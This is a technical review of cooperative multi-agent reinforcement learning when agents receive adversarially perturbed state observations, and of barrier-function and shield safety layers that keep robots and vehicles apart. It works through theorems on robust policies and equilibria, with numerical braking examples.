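# Cooperative multi-agent systems under perturbed states, and their safety enforcement by barrier functions and shields

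## Learning teams, false states and safety layers

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or programs that act in the same environment and share a goal. Examples include warehouse robots that move stock together and automated cars that decide among themselves which enters a roundabout first. Engineers often train such teams by reinforcement learning. Each agent tries actions, the team receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase that reward.

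Trained agents can still fail in two ways. They act on a description of the world that may be false because a sensor is noisy, an estimate is off or an attacker has tampered with the data. Also, behaviour that earns a high reward on average can still occasionally make two robots collide. To prevent collisions, engineers add a safety layer, a component that checks or changes the agents' actions so that a safety requirement holds. However, the safety layer usually reads the same description of the world as the agents, so the same errors can affect it too.

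### How a team learns

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov game. At each time step every agent picks an action, and these actions and the world's current state determine the probabilities of the next state. In the cooperative version all agents share a single reward and try to maximise the expected team return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

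Few real agents see the whole state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore states the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This model adds a set of possible observations for each agent, and fixed probabilities for what the agents observe given the true state and their last actions. An agent's policy maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action. Many researchers simplify this by letting the policy depend only on the latest observation, but Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

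Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but very small problems. For four agents that each have four actions and five possible observations, Amato's count of the possible joint policies over ten steps has more than 23 million digits. Learning methods therefore search by trial and error for a good policy rather than the best one.

Most of them rely on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use anything it likes: the true state, every agent's observations, every agent's actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. The extra information often enters through a critic, a neural network that estimates the team return to expect from a given situation and so tells the algorithm which way to adjust the policies. Three methods turn up again and again in experiments:

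- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as accelerations, and trains the policies against a critic that takes in what all the agents observe and do. It has fallen out of wide use but survives as a baseline.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) also has a central critic, and limits how far a policy can move in one update. It is the most widely used method of this family.
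- QMIX has no separate critic. Each agent learns scores for its own actions, and a mixing network combines them so that a rise in one agent's score never lowers the team's. Each agent can then simply take its own top-scoring action.

The critic and the mixing network are the parts of the system with access to the true state. They run only during training, so neither is available when the deployed team receives a false state.

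### When the state is false

A perturbed state is an agent's observation of the world when it differs from the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formulated the problem for a single agent in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the true state s with another state from an allowed set. The agent chooses its action based on the replacement, but the next state depends on that action and s. In their example, a car with a faulty position reading plans a route that would be sensible from the reported position, but hits a wall because it is somewhere else.

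*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends this to teams. Each agent has its own adversary, so two agents can receive contradictory reports of the same state. In the experiments, an adversary can report any state ρ with ‖ρ − s‖∞ ≤ d, where s is the true state and d is the perturbation budget. This norm measures the largest error in any single coordinate, so d caps the error in each coordinate separately. With d = 0.1, a coordinate whose true value is 2.0 may be reported as anything from 1.9 to 2.1, and all the others may be off by as much at the same time. Some limit is necessary because an adversary that could report any state would leave the agents with no usable information about the true one.

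A Dec-POMDP allows for noisy observations but does not cover this problem, because its observation probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agents adopt, whereas a worst-case adversary chooses its errors based on that policy. Han and colleagues prove that their game reduces to a Dec-POMDP once the adversary's behaviour is fixed, so the difficulty lies in guarding against all the adversaries at once.

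In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary reduces the best policy's total reward to zero by misreporting the state. The policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the agent takes the wrong action in every state. An agent that acted at random would still earn some reward. Random errors in the reported state can be just as large as the adversary's, but they would do less harm because the agent would still take the right action some of the time.

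The gap also appears in trained teams. In Han and colleagues' tests on a three-agent navigation task, MADDPG averaged a reward of about −389 with true states, −488 under random noise and −538 under trained adversaries (nearer to zero is better). Those adversaries were trained against agents using Han and colleagues' own method, so adversaries trained against MADDPG agents might lower the reward further.

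*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors in what agents observe from errors in what they do and from changes in the environment. An action disturbance leaves the agent's observation correct but mixes some other behaviour into its own. An environment disturbance changes a physical quantity, such as a mass, so that the same action has a different effect. The paper also distinguishes robustness, the performance a policy retains while the disturbance lasts, from resilience, its recovery once the disturbance has ended. The study found that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to another.

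A safety layer that reads the state correctly can stop a bad action, whatever caused it. If the reading is false, the layer checks the action against the wrong state and may allow a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

### Staying inside a safe set

Computer scientists have long distinguished safety, which requires that bad things never happen, from liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to control theory. The safe set contains the states that meet the safety requirement. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and a controller is safe if it makes the safe set forward invariant. A safe controller may still fail to ensure liveness. For example, two robots that block each other in a corridor forever are safe but never reach their destinations, which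 engineers call a deadlock.

Barrier functions and shields, the main kinds of safety layer, act on every step. An alternative is to seek safety through the reward alone, by penalising collisions or limiting their expected cost, but Amato points out that limits on expected cost still allow individual violations.

In one example of a safe set, two robots approach each other on a line. Each can brake at 1 m/s², and they must stay at least 1 m apart. If they are 5 m apart, how fast can they safely approach each other?

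If both brake fully, their closing speed v falls by 2 m/s every second. They need v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop and have 5 − 1 = 4 metres to spare, so v can be at most 4 m/s. As a check, if each robot travels at 2 m/s, each stops after two seconds and 2 m, leaving 1 m between them. This calculation applies the rule that *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses for pairs of robots with different braking limits.

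The rule must account for speed as well as distance. At 5 m apart and closing at 5 m/s, the robots have not yet broken the 1 m limit, but they need 6.25 m to stop and will collide whatever they do. A useful safe set therefore contains only states from which the robots can still stop in time.

Now suppose the state is false, and the sensors report a gap of 6 m when the true gap is 5 m. The same arithmetic then permits about 4.5 m/s, from which the robots need 5 m to stop. They come to rest just touching, because the 1 m error uses up the whole 1 m margin even though both robots followed the rule.

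### Three ways to correct an action

The nominal action is the action a learned policy proposes, before any correction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods with hard guarantees by what they do to the nominal action: masking, replacement or projection.

This time the two robots are 5 m apart but closing at only 3 m/s. They choose a new action every half second, and each proposes to accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s². Half a second later they would be 3.25 m apart and closing at 4 m/s, which is above the 3 m/s limit for that distance. The proposal is therefore unsafe, but coasting would be safe.

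Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses one. If the robots can brake, coast or accelerate, and accelerating is unsafe, the layer leaves only braking and coasting. This requires a quick way to compute a reasonably large set of safe actions in every state.

Replacement lets the policy propose any action and swaps unsafe proposals for safe ones. The substitute is often a fallback known in advance to be safe, here full braking by both robots. Replacement needs only one verified action per state, so it is practical when time is short. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the change can be abrupt, because the command can jump from the nominal action straight to full braking.

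Projection replaces the nominal action with the closest safe one. In the example, both robots may still accelerate, but only at about 0.14 m/s². The method needs a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for accelerations but may not exist for a list such as "turn left, pick up, wait". A barrier filter is a projection whose constraint comes from a control barrier function. This function of the state is nonnegative on the safe set, and some allowed control can always keep it from becoming negative. A shield usually masks or replaces discrete actions, and its designers compute it from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment.

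All three methods depend on a check that may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this check needs a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, including uncertainty. Their framework also assumes that the state is fully observable to within a bounded precision. Amato notes that two barrier methods for learning teams evaluate the barrier condition on the state, so neither applies directly to a Dec-POMDP. Much of the theory of safety layers therefore assumes that the observed state is correct, or at least that its error is bounded.

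### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody would think to test, but no others. Xu and colleagues prove that their barrier filter for automated vehicles finds a safe control at every step, provided that the vehicles follow the model exactly at each sampling instant, start where collisions are still avoidable, and share their states over reliable, delay-free communication. The proof therefore does not cover a car that broadcasts a wrong position.

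One successful simulated attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a better adversary might have succeeded.

To find out which design choices make a team more or less robust, researchers need controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments in which they changed one training setting at a time, so they can attribute a difference in performance to that setting. Their findings hold for the tasks, algorithms and disturbance sizes they tried. The findings may also hold more widely, but the experiments did not test that.

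Recorded traffic includes behaviour that no programmer scripted. Xu and colleagues used recordings of 1264 human-driven vehicles in a roundabout, covering 115 km, and their safeguarded policies had no collisions while cutting the median travel time by 14%. This is good evidence that the filter need not slow traffic severely, but weak evidence that it prevents collisions. If collisions occurred at a constant rate per kilometre, none in 115 km would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one about every 38 km, so the case for safety has to rest on the proof.

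Physical tests expose a method to wheel slip, delays and sensor errors that its designers may have left out of the model. Wang and colleagues proved their barrier certificates safe, simulated them, and then ran them on four real robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a robot testbed open to remote users and includes a run in which ten small robots swap positions under the same kind of certificate. A few such runs can show that an assumption was wrong, but not how often a rare failure will occur.

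## Proofs about teams whose agents are shown false states

When all agents see the true state, a finite cooperative game always has a joint policy that is best from every starting state. Han and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when agents are shown false states, but one that is best in a weaker sense always does. The guarantee is lost because the adversaries know the true state and the agents do not.

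### The state-adversarial Markov game

Han and colleagues' state-adversarial Markov game models n agents, each with its own adversary. At every step, adversary i sees the true state s and sends agent i a perturbed state ρⁱ from an admissible set 𝒫ₛⁱ. This set always contains s, so the adversary can send the true state. The sets can differ between agents. In state s₁, for example, one adversary might be limited to s₁ and s₂, and another to s₁ and s₃.

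Agent i then draws its action from πⁱ(aⁱ | ρⁱ), a probability distribution that depends only on the latest report ρⁱ. The reward r(s, a) for the joint action a and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of the next state s′ still depend on the true state s, so a false report can do harm only by changing the agents' actions.

Let π stand for the agents' joint policy and χ for the adversaries' joint policy. The value V(s; π, χ) is the expected team return from the starting state s. The worst-case value is the lowest that any admissible adversaries can make it:

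V̄(s; π) = min over χ of V(s; π, χ)

### Fixed adversaries and optimal ones

Fixed adversaries turn the game into a Dec-POMDP. The proof sets the probability that an agent observes o in state s to the probability that its adversary reports o in s. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar theorem for attackers that alter actions as well as observations. Engineers can treat such attackers as part of the environment without changing the value of any joint policy, and then train the team with standard methods.

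The problem is even easier if the fixed adversary's policy is a bijection, meaning that each state is the report for exactly one true state. The adversary then only renames the states, so the agents face an ordinary Markov game under the new names and can do as well as if they saw the true states.

The problem becomes harder when the adversaries can adapt to the team. Han and colleagues prove that, for any given team policy, some adversary policy is the worst from every starting state. They treat all the adversaries as a single decision-maker, whose actions are the joint reports it may send and whose reward is the negative of the team's reward. The agents' policy is part of its environment. Since this decision-maker sees the true state, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process (a Markov game with one player), and a finite one always has a policy that is best from every state. However,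 *SAJA* (2025), which also covers attacks on actions, treats computing the globally optimal attack as intractable and instead uses one that looks a single step ahead.

### A game with no best policy

The same does not hold for the agents, as Han and colleagues show with a game of two agents, two states and two actions. In state 1, the team earns a reward of 1 and moves to state 2 if both agents choose the same action; otherwise it earns nothing and stays. In state 2, it earns 1 and stays if they choose different actions; otherwise it earns nothing and returns to state 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so a team that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Each adversary may report either state at any time.

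With true reports, the agents should match their actions in state 1 and differ in state 2, which is worth 100 from either start. But adversaries that swap the two reports make every choice wrong. The worst-case values of this policy and of three policies that ignore the reports are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match if the report is state 1, differ if it is state 2 | 0 | 0 |
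| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

A team that always matches alternates between the states and earns 1 on every second step, hence the 50.25, which is 1/(1 − 0.99²).

Agents that always choose different actions earn the maximum, 100, from state 2. A policy that is best from every state would therefore have to earn 100 from state 2 and at least 50.25 from state 1. To earn anything in state 1, the agents must sometimes choose the same action after the reports they receive there. The adversaries can then send the same reports in state 2, where matching loses the reward, so no policy is best from both states.

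The two values of each policy that ignores the reports add up to 100, and no policy's two worst-case values can add up to more. If the adversaries always report state 1, the agents cannot tell where they started, so their choices have the same probabilities from either start. Each run from one state can therefore be paired with an equally likely run from the other in which the agents make the same choices. Both runs change state when the agents' choices match and stay where they are when the choices differ, so the runs are always in opposite states and exactly one of them earns 1 at each step. Against these adversaries the policy's two values therefore add up to exactly 100, and its worst-case value from each start can be no higher than its value here.

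This argument also covers agents that remember all their past reports and actions but do not observe the rewards. Memory does help if the team knows its starting state. From state 1, the agents can match once, which earns 1 and takes them to state 2, and then differ at every later step. This plan is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 from state 1, about twice what any memoryless policy can guarantee there, but it earns nothing from state 2.

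The game also shows why training against one fixed adversary is risky. When the report is state 1, the agents should choose the same action if the reports are true, but different actions if the adversaries swap the reports. Each policy earns 100 against the adversaries it suits and 0 against the others.

### When an equilibrium fails to exist

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Han and colleagues define a robust version for their game, in which, from every starting state, no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy and no adversary can lower it by changing only its own.

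Such an equilibrium exists for any single state considered alone. Han and colleagues set up a game between the n agents and the n adversaries in which an agent's strategy lists an action for each report it might receive. Classical theorems guarantee that this game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. In an ordinary Markov game, one can build an equilibrium for the whole game by playing each state's equilibrium whenever the team is in that state. The same construction works when the rewards or transition probabilities are uncertain, because the agents still know which state they are in. For instance, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) proves under its assumptions that an equilibrium exists when the transition model is uncertain. Agents that receive false states cannot use this construction, because the same report may require different actions in different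 true states.

To prove that an equilibrium may not exist, Han and colleagues alter the game above so that the team stays in state 1 if the agents match there and moves to state 2 if they differ. They argue that the agents must always match for an equilibrium in state 1 and always differ for one in state 2, and that no policy can do both.

This leaves out an equilibrium in which each agent tosses a fair coin. The agents then match half the time, and neither can change that alone because its partner's coin is still random. The adversaries cannot change it either, because the agents ignore them. Coin tossing therefore satisfies the definition, with a value of 50 from each state. Always matching would be worth 100 from state 1 and 99 from state 2, but the agents would have to switch together. An equilibrium may therefore be a bad target for a cooperative team even where one exists.

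The theorem is still true, because the altered game has no equilibrium if a single agent chooses directly between "match" and "differ". (Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect would make this a team game.) Whatever the adversary reports, always matching guarantees a return of 100 from state 1, and always differing guarantees 100 from state 2. In an equilibrium the agent must get at least 100 from both starting states, so it must match after every report the adversary sends in state 1 and differ after every report the adversary sends in state 2. But the adversary can then swap the reports and reduce the return to zero, so no pair of policies is an equilibrium.

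*A Robust Mean-Field Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations on Agent States* uses a similar model, the state-adversarial stochastic game, and also states that a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

### The bijection condition of He and colleagues

An overlapping group of researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, let each adversary choose an action b, which a function f combines with the true state to produce the report f(s, b). They state that a robust equilibrium exists under five conditions:

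- the rewards are bounded;
- the sets of states and actions are finite;
- the rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time;
- all agents share one reward;
- for each fixed s, the function f(s, ·) is a bijection.

Read literally, the bijection condition requires only that, in each true state, different adversary actions lead to different reports and every report is available. Any adversary that chooses the report directly meets this condition, including those in Han and colleagues' games. The single-agent game without an equilibrium also has such an adversary and meets the other four conditions, so the theorem cannot hold as written.

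The proof by He and colleagues has a gap where it goes from one state to many. For each true state, they construct a separate game in which one player picks the reports and the other answers them. Each game has an equilibrium, but the equilibrium answer to a given report may differ between games, and an agent that sees only the report cannot know which answer to use.

He and colleagues also explain the condition in a stronger form, in which adversaries with deterministic policies permute the states. Han and colleagues similarly describe it as a bijective mapping for the adversaries' policies. Under this version, an adversary may no longer give two true states the same report, which ordinary sensor error can do. For example, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, true readings of 2.0 and 2.1 can both appear as 2.05.

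Even the stronger version is not enough if the adversary can choose the permutation, because the swap that ruins the single-agent game is a permutation. If the permutation is fixed, the game is an ordinary Markov game with renamed states, and an equilibrium exists. On that reading the two papers are compatible, since an equilibrium is certain to exist when each report always corresponds to the same true state, but may not exist when the adversary can make the reports ambiguous.

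A similar caution applies to the values that both papers compute. Each paper uses an equation to define a state's value as the best result the agents can guarantee from that state against the worst reports, including the discounted value of the next state. Each update based on this equation shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. But the equation lets the agents use a separate policy for each true state. If the team in Han and colleagues' first game chooses as one player, the solution gives both states a value of 100, but no actual policy can guarantee an average above 50 over the two starting states.

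He and colleagues also prove that a table-based learning algorithm converges to the solution of their equation. The proof assumes that the algorithm visits every combination of state and actions infinitely often and that an equilibrium exists at each update. Even if the values converge, there may be no policy that achieves them.

### The policy that does exist

Since no policy need be best from every state, Han and colleagues weight the states by how likely the team is to start in them. They define a robust agent policy as one that maximises

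Σ Pr(s₀) V̄(s₀; π)

which is the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. If the sets of states and actions are finite, such a policy always exists.

The proof first shows that the expected return varies continuously with the probabilities in π and χ. The expected reward at any one step does, and discounting makes distant steps negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes at most about 0.004. The minimum of the return over the adversaries' policies is therefore continuous too. The team's possible policies form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum, so some team policy maximizes this minimum.

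In the first two-state game, the best memoryless policy depends only on p, the probability of starting in state 1. Always differing has value 100(1 − p), and always matching has value about 49.75 + 0.5p. The two values are equal at p = ½. Always differing is best when p is smaller, and always matching is best when p is larger.

A wrong estimate of p can lead to a much worse choice of policy. A designer who believes that p is 0.4 will choose always to differ and expect 60. If p is really 0.9, the team gets 10, whereas always matching would have earned about 50. Someone with no reliable estimate of p might prefer the coin toss, which guarantees 50 from either start. But the coin toss is never strictly better than both alternatives by Han and colleagues' criterion.

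### How far the theorems reach

The existence theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, but robots have continuous positions and speeds. Han and colleagues' experiments use a two-dimensional world with continuous coordinates, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A designer can divide the space into a grid, but exact methods then soon become impractical. The algorithm by He and colleagues stores a value for each agent and each combination of a state, the agents' actions and the adversaries' actions. With three agents, 1,000 states, four actions per agent and nine choices per adversary, it stores about 140 million values, and it must also solve a game at every update.

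The continuity argument shows that a best policy exists, but gives no procedure for finding it. Han and colleagues use a method called RMA3C to train neural networks for the agents and the adversaries against each other, but the argument does not guarantee that this training will reach the best policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a convergence result for the adversary only. The adversary learns to lower the team's reward while keeping its own choices varied, and its policy converges to a global optimum for that combined goal. This may make it a better training opponent, but the result does not show that the team's policy converges to a robust one.

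The most substantial recent advance is for a single agent with memory. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) let both the agent and the adversary act on everything they have seen and done. They prove that even then there may be no policy that is best from every starting point, which settles a question Zhang and colleagues left open in 2020. But for any given starting distribution, at least one policy maximises the worst-case return, and the policies that do so are exactly those that form part of an equilibrium.

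Kaplowitz and colleagues also show how to compute such a policy to within any chosen error ε. They split each time step into two halves, so that the adversary selects a report in one half and the agent acts in the other. They replace the discount factor γ with √γ and divide the rewards by √γ, which leaves the total return unchanged. Only one player sees the true state in the resulting game, and they adapt an existing solver to it. They ran the method on small games they could check by hand and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

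It is not obvious how to extend this to teams. The theorem assumes that each player remembers everything it has observed and done. A team with separate adversaries does not behave like one such player, because agent 2 does not know which report agent 1 received.

Another line of single-agent work appears to avoid the trade-off. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites proofs from 2024 and 2025 that, within the ISA-MDP framework, an optimal robust policy exists and agrees with the policy that is best under true states. The counterexamples remain valid, so the framework must exclude games like the first two-state game, where the best policy under true states has a worst-case value of zero.

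All these theorems concern expected return, and a policy can maximise that and still be unsafe. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 50 points, and a shortcut across another robot's path gains 1 point but carries a 1% chance of a collision under the worst reports. The expected loss from collisions is 0.5 points, which is less than the gain, so a policy that maximises worst-case return takes the shortcut. A large enough penalty would change this decision, but with any finite penalty the policy would still risk a collision if the probability were low enough.

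## Proofs that a barrier function keeps several agents apart

A barrier filter limits actions directly, so it blocks a risky shortcut no matter how much return the shortcut would bring. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) proves that such a filter keeps any number of robots apart as long as it can always find an allowed action. The filter can always find one for two robots, but not always for three.

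### The barrier condition

The theory covers systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the control. For a team of robots, x contains all their positions and velocities and u contains their accelerations. The safe set consists of the states in which a chosen function h(x) is zero or more. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Wang and colleagues use κ(h) = γh³, where γ is a positive constant. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in a region containing the safe set has an allowed control that satisfies the condition.

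Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and at h = 0 the function may not fall at all. To prove forward invariance, one compares h with the solution of ż = −γz³ that starts from the same value. That solution is z(t) = z(0)/√(1 + 2γz(0)²t), which keeps falling but never reaches zero, and h can never drop below it. If γ = 1 and h starts at 0.5, h is still at least 0.2 after ten seconds. The theorem also requires the control to vary smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity) for the equations of motion to have a single solution.

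For a given state, ḣ is a linear function of u, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality on the accelerations. The filter can therefore choose the accelerations by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

minimise Σ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖², subject to the barrier condition for every pair of robots and the acceleration limit of each robot

Here ûᵢ is robot i's nominal action.

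### A barrier for two robots

The pair barrier generalises the earlier braking calculation. Let d be the distance between two robots, D the safe distance, c their closing speed, and a₁ and a₂ the strongest braking each can manage. The robots need c²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) metres to stop approaching each other and have d − D metres. Solving for the highest safe closing speed and subtracting the actual one gives the barrier:

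h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − c

In the plane, c includes only the component of the relative velocity along the line between the robots, so two robots passing side by side can move at any speed.

The two robots introduced earlier can each brake at 1 m/s² and must stay 1 m apart. At a distance of 5 m and a closing speed of 3.5 m/s, h is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the state is safe. Let u₁ and u₂ be the robots' accelerations towards each other. On a line, the barrier condition then becomes

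u₁ + u₂ ≤ γh³ − (a₁ + a₂)c/√(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

With γ = 1 the right-hand side is 0.125 − 1.75 = −1.625, so the two robots' decelerations must add up to at least 1.625 m/s², out of the 2 m/s² available. If both policies output an acceleration of 1 m/s², the quadratic program makes each robot brake at about 0.81 m/s² instead.

The constant γ sets how late the filter intervenes. With γ = 14 the right-hand side is zero, so the robots can coast but must brake harder soon afterwards.

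With only two robots, this program always has a solution. Inside the safe set, c is at most √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)), so the last term of the inequality is at most a₁ + a₂, and the condition holds when both robots brake fully.

A larger team has one such constraint for every pair, so 20 robots have 190. Wang and colleagues prove that robots far enough apart can ignore each other, since no action by either could break the condition. Their formula gives this distance as 8.8 m for robots with the brakes above, a top speed of 2 m/s and γ = 1.

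### Dividing the constraint between the robots

A pair constraint limits the sum of two accelerations, so solving it exactly requires a computer that controls both robots. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the constraint between the robots in proportion to their braking power, a₁ and a₂. If b is the right-hand side of the inequality, robot 1 must satisfy u₁ ≤ b·a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and robot 2 must satisfy u₂ ≤ b·a₂/(a₁ + a₂). These two inequalities add up to the original one, so the pair stays safe without either robot needing the other's chosen acceleration.

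The proportional split also keeps each robot's share within its braking limit. Suppose robot 1 can brake at 1.5 m/s² and robot 2 at 0.5 m/s². The total is still 2 m/s², so b is still −1.625. The proportional shares are about 1.22 and 0.41 m/s², which both robots can achieve. An equal split would require 0.81 m/s² from robot 2, which is more than it can achieve.

Dividing the computation among the robots makes it much faster. On a laptop, the central program took 238 milliseconds per step for 100 robots, whereas each robot's own program took about 8. However, dividing it sometimes makes the robots brake more than they need to. In the example with equal brakes, suppose robot 1's policy already outputs full braking and robot 2's outputs coasting. A central program would require robot 2 to brake at only the missing 0.625 m/s², but the divided constraint still requires 0.81 m/s².

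In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues describe a different division, in which a robot can compute its share from an estimate of its neighbour's braking limit, provided that the estimate is never too high. Each robot starts with a low estimate and raises it when it observes the neighbour accelerating harder than that. They also prove that robots may use different values of γ. A robot with a large γ holds its course while its neighbours go around it, so a designer could give an ambulance priority by assigning it a large γ.

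### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and the example of two robots at 5 m and 3.5 m/s shows how little room there is for breaking them:

- Each robot knows the exact relative positions and velocities of its neighbours.
- The model of the robots' motion is correct. If robot 2's brakes deliver only half their rated 1 m/s², the pair needs 4.08 m to stop rather than 3.06 m. Even if both brake fully at once, they end up 8 cm too close.
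- The neighbours cooperate. If robot 2 never brakes, robot 1 needs 6.1 m to bring the closing speed to zero, and it has 4 m.
- The condition holds at every instant. With γ = 14 the robots may coast at 5 m. If they choose a new action only every half second, they will be 3.25 m apart and still closing at 3.5 m/s when they next choose. They then need 3.06 m to stop and have 2.25 m to spare, so they come to rest 0.19 m apart.
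- Every robot's quadratic program has a solution at every moment.

Time steps also cause errors when robots divide a constraint. Xu and colleagues point out that splitting a pair condition equally between two robots is exact only in continuous time, because the robots' motions interact over a finite step. For example, suppose one robot is 2 m east of another and both move 1 m north. If each assumes the other stays still, each computes that the gap will widen to 2.24 m, but it stays at 2 m.

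Even with perfect information about the state and the dynamics, a barrier filter's optimization problem may have no solution, or its solution may leave the robots standing still forever. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), rates the guarantees of safety layers as holding in practice as well as in theory if the robots' dynamics are known, which is too generous for barrier filters.

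### When the brakes are too weak for the condition

A function that is nonnegative on the desired safe set is a candidate barrier. It is valid if every state in that set has an allowed control that satisfies the barrier condition. Xu and colleagues note that no general method produces valid barriers when controls have limits, so engineers often use candidates and hope that the optimization program stays solvable.

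For a car, the obvious candidate for a barrier function is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a minimum clearance. A common version of the barrier condition for discrete time steps allows this margin to shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. Xu and colleagues' simulations use a speed limit of 50 km/h, a braking limit of 6 m/s² and a step length of 0.1 s. With these values, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at the speed limit covers 1.39 m per step. If λ = 0.1, the condition allows the car to keep its speed until the margin is down to 13.9 m, but the car needs about 16 m to stop. By the time the filter first requires braking, a collision is unavoidable, and within a few steps no allowed control will satisfy the condition.

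A smaller λ solves this problem. With λ = 0.04, the filter starts to slow the car when the margin is about 35 m, and the required braking never exceeds 5.6 m/s². But the car begins to brake at more than twice its stopping distance, which would leave a lot of road unused in dense traffic.

A better remedy is to include the speed in the barrier, as the braking-distance barrier does. This is why full braking always works for two robots. Xu and colleagues' own barrier goes further and predicts the whole braking manoeuvre of every vehicle, which gives recursive feasibility.

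The difficulty comes from inertia, because robots with limited acceleration cannot stop instantly to satisfy the constraints. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) treats robots whose velocity can change instantly. These robots can always stop, and standing still satisfies every constraint as long as all the barriers are nonnegative.

### A robot caught between two others

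A program can also have no solution even when each of its constraints can be satisfied on its own. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) calls this a conflict and distinguishes it from the failure of a single constraint.

Suppose a robot stands still in a corridor while two others approach it from the left and the right, each 5 m away and moving at 3.5 m/s. All three can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and γ = 1. Each approaching robot forms a pair with the middle one, and both pairs are in the state from the earlier example, with h = 0.5. The middle robot cannot satisfy both pairs' constraints, because the left-hand pair's requires it to accelerate to the right at 0.81 m/s² or more and the right-hand pair's requires at least the same acceleration to the left.

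A central computer could not keep the team from breaking the limit either, because each approaching robot needs 6.1 m to stop and has only 4 m. The pair barrier accepts this state because it assumes that the middle robot will back away from whichever robot is approaching, but the middle robot has no room to do so. Therefore, even when every pair is safe, the team may be unable to avoid breaking the limit.

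At lower speeds, dividing the constraints among the robots can by itself create a conflict. Suppose the two outer robots are each 1.81 m from the middle one and approach it at 1 m/s. Each needs 0.5 m to stop and has 0.81 m. The pair condition requires about 0.6 m/s² of braking per pair, which a central program would assign entirely to the outer robots. Under the divided constraint, the middle robot must supply half of each amount, so it would have to accelerate at 0.3 m/s² in opposite directions at once, which is impossible.

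Robots with limited brakes often cannot recover from such failures by following the barrier condition. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2016 that they would recover, because the condition requires h to rise again once it is negative. But when two robots approach head-on with h below zero, meeting the condition would take more than full braking from both.

Many filters instead relax the constraints by adding a slack variable, which lets a constraint be broken for a large penalty, so that the program always has a solution. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) guarantees a solution for two missiles. For larger groups it uses slack variables ranked by priority, which weakens the guarantee for the less urgent constraints. In the corridor at 3.5 m/s, slack would give the middle robot an action, but no action could keep it 1 m from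 both its neighbours.

The 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues tackles the cause with a stricter barrier, which accepts a state only if both robots can brake to a complete standstill without coming too close. For a head-on approach at speeds v₁ and v₂ this means

d ≥ D + v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂)

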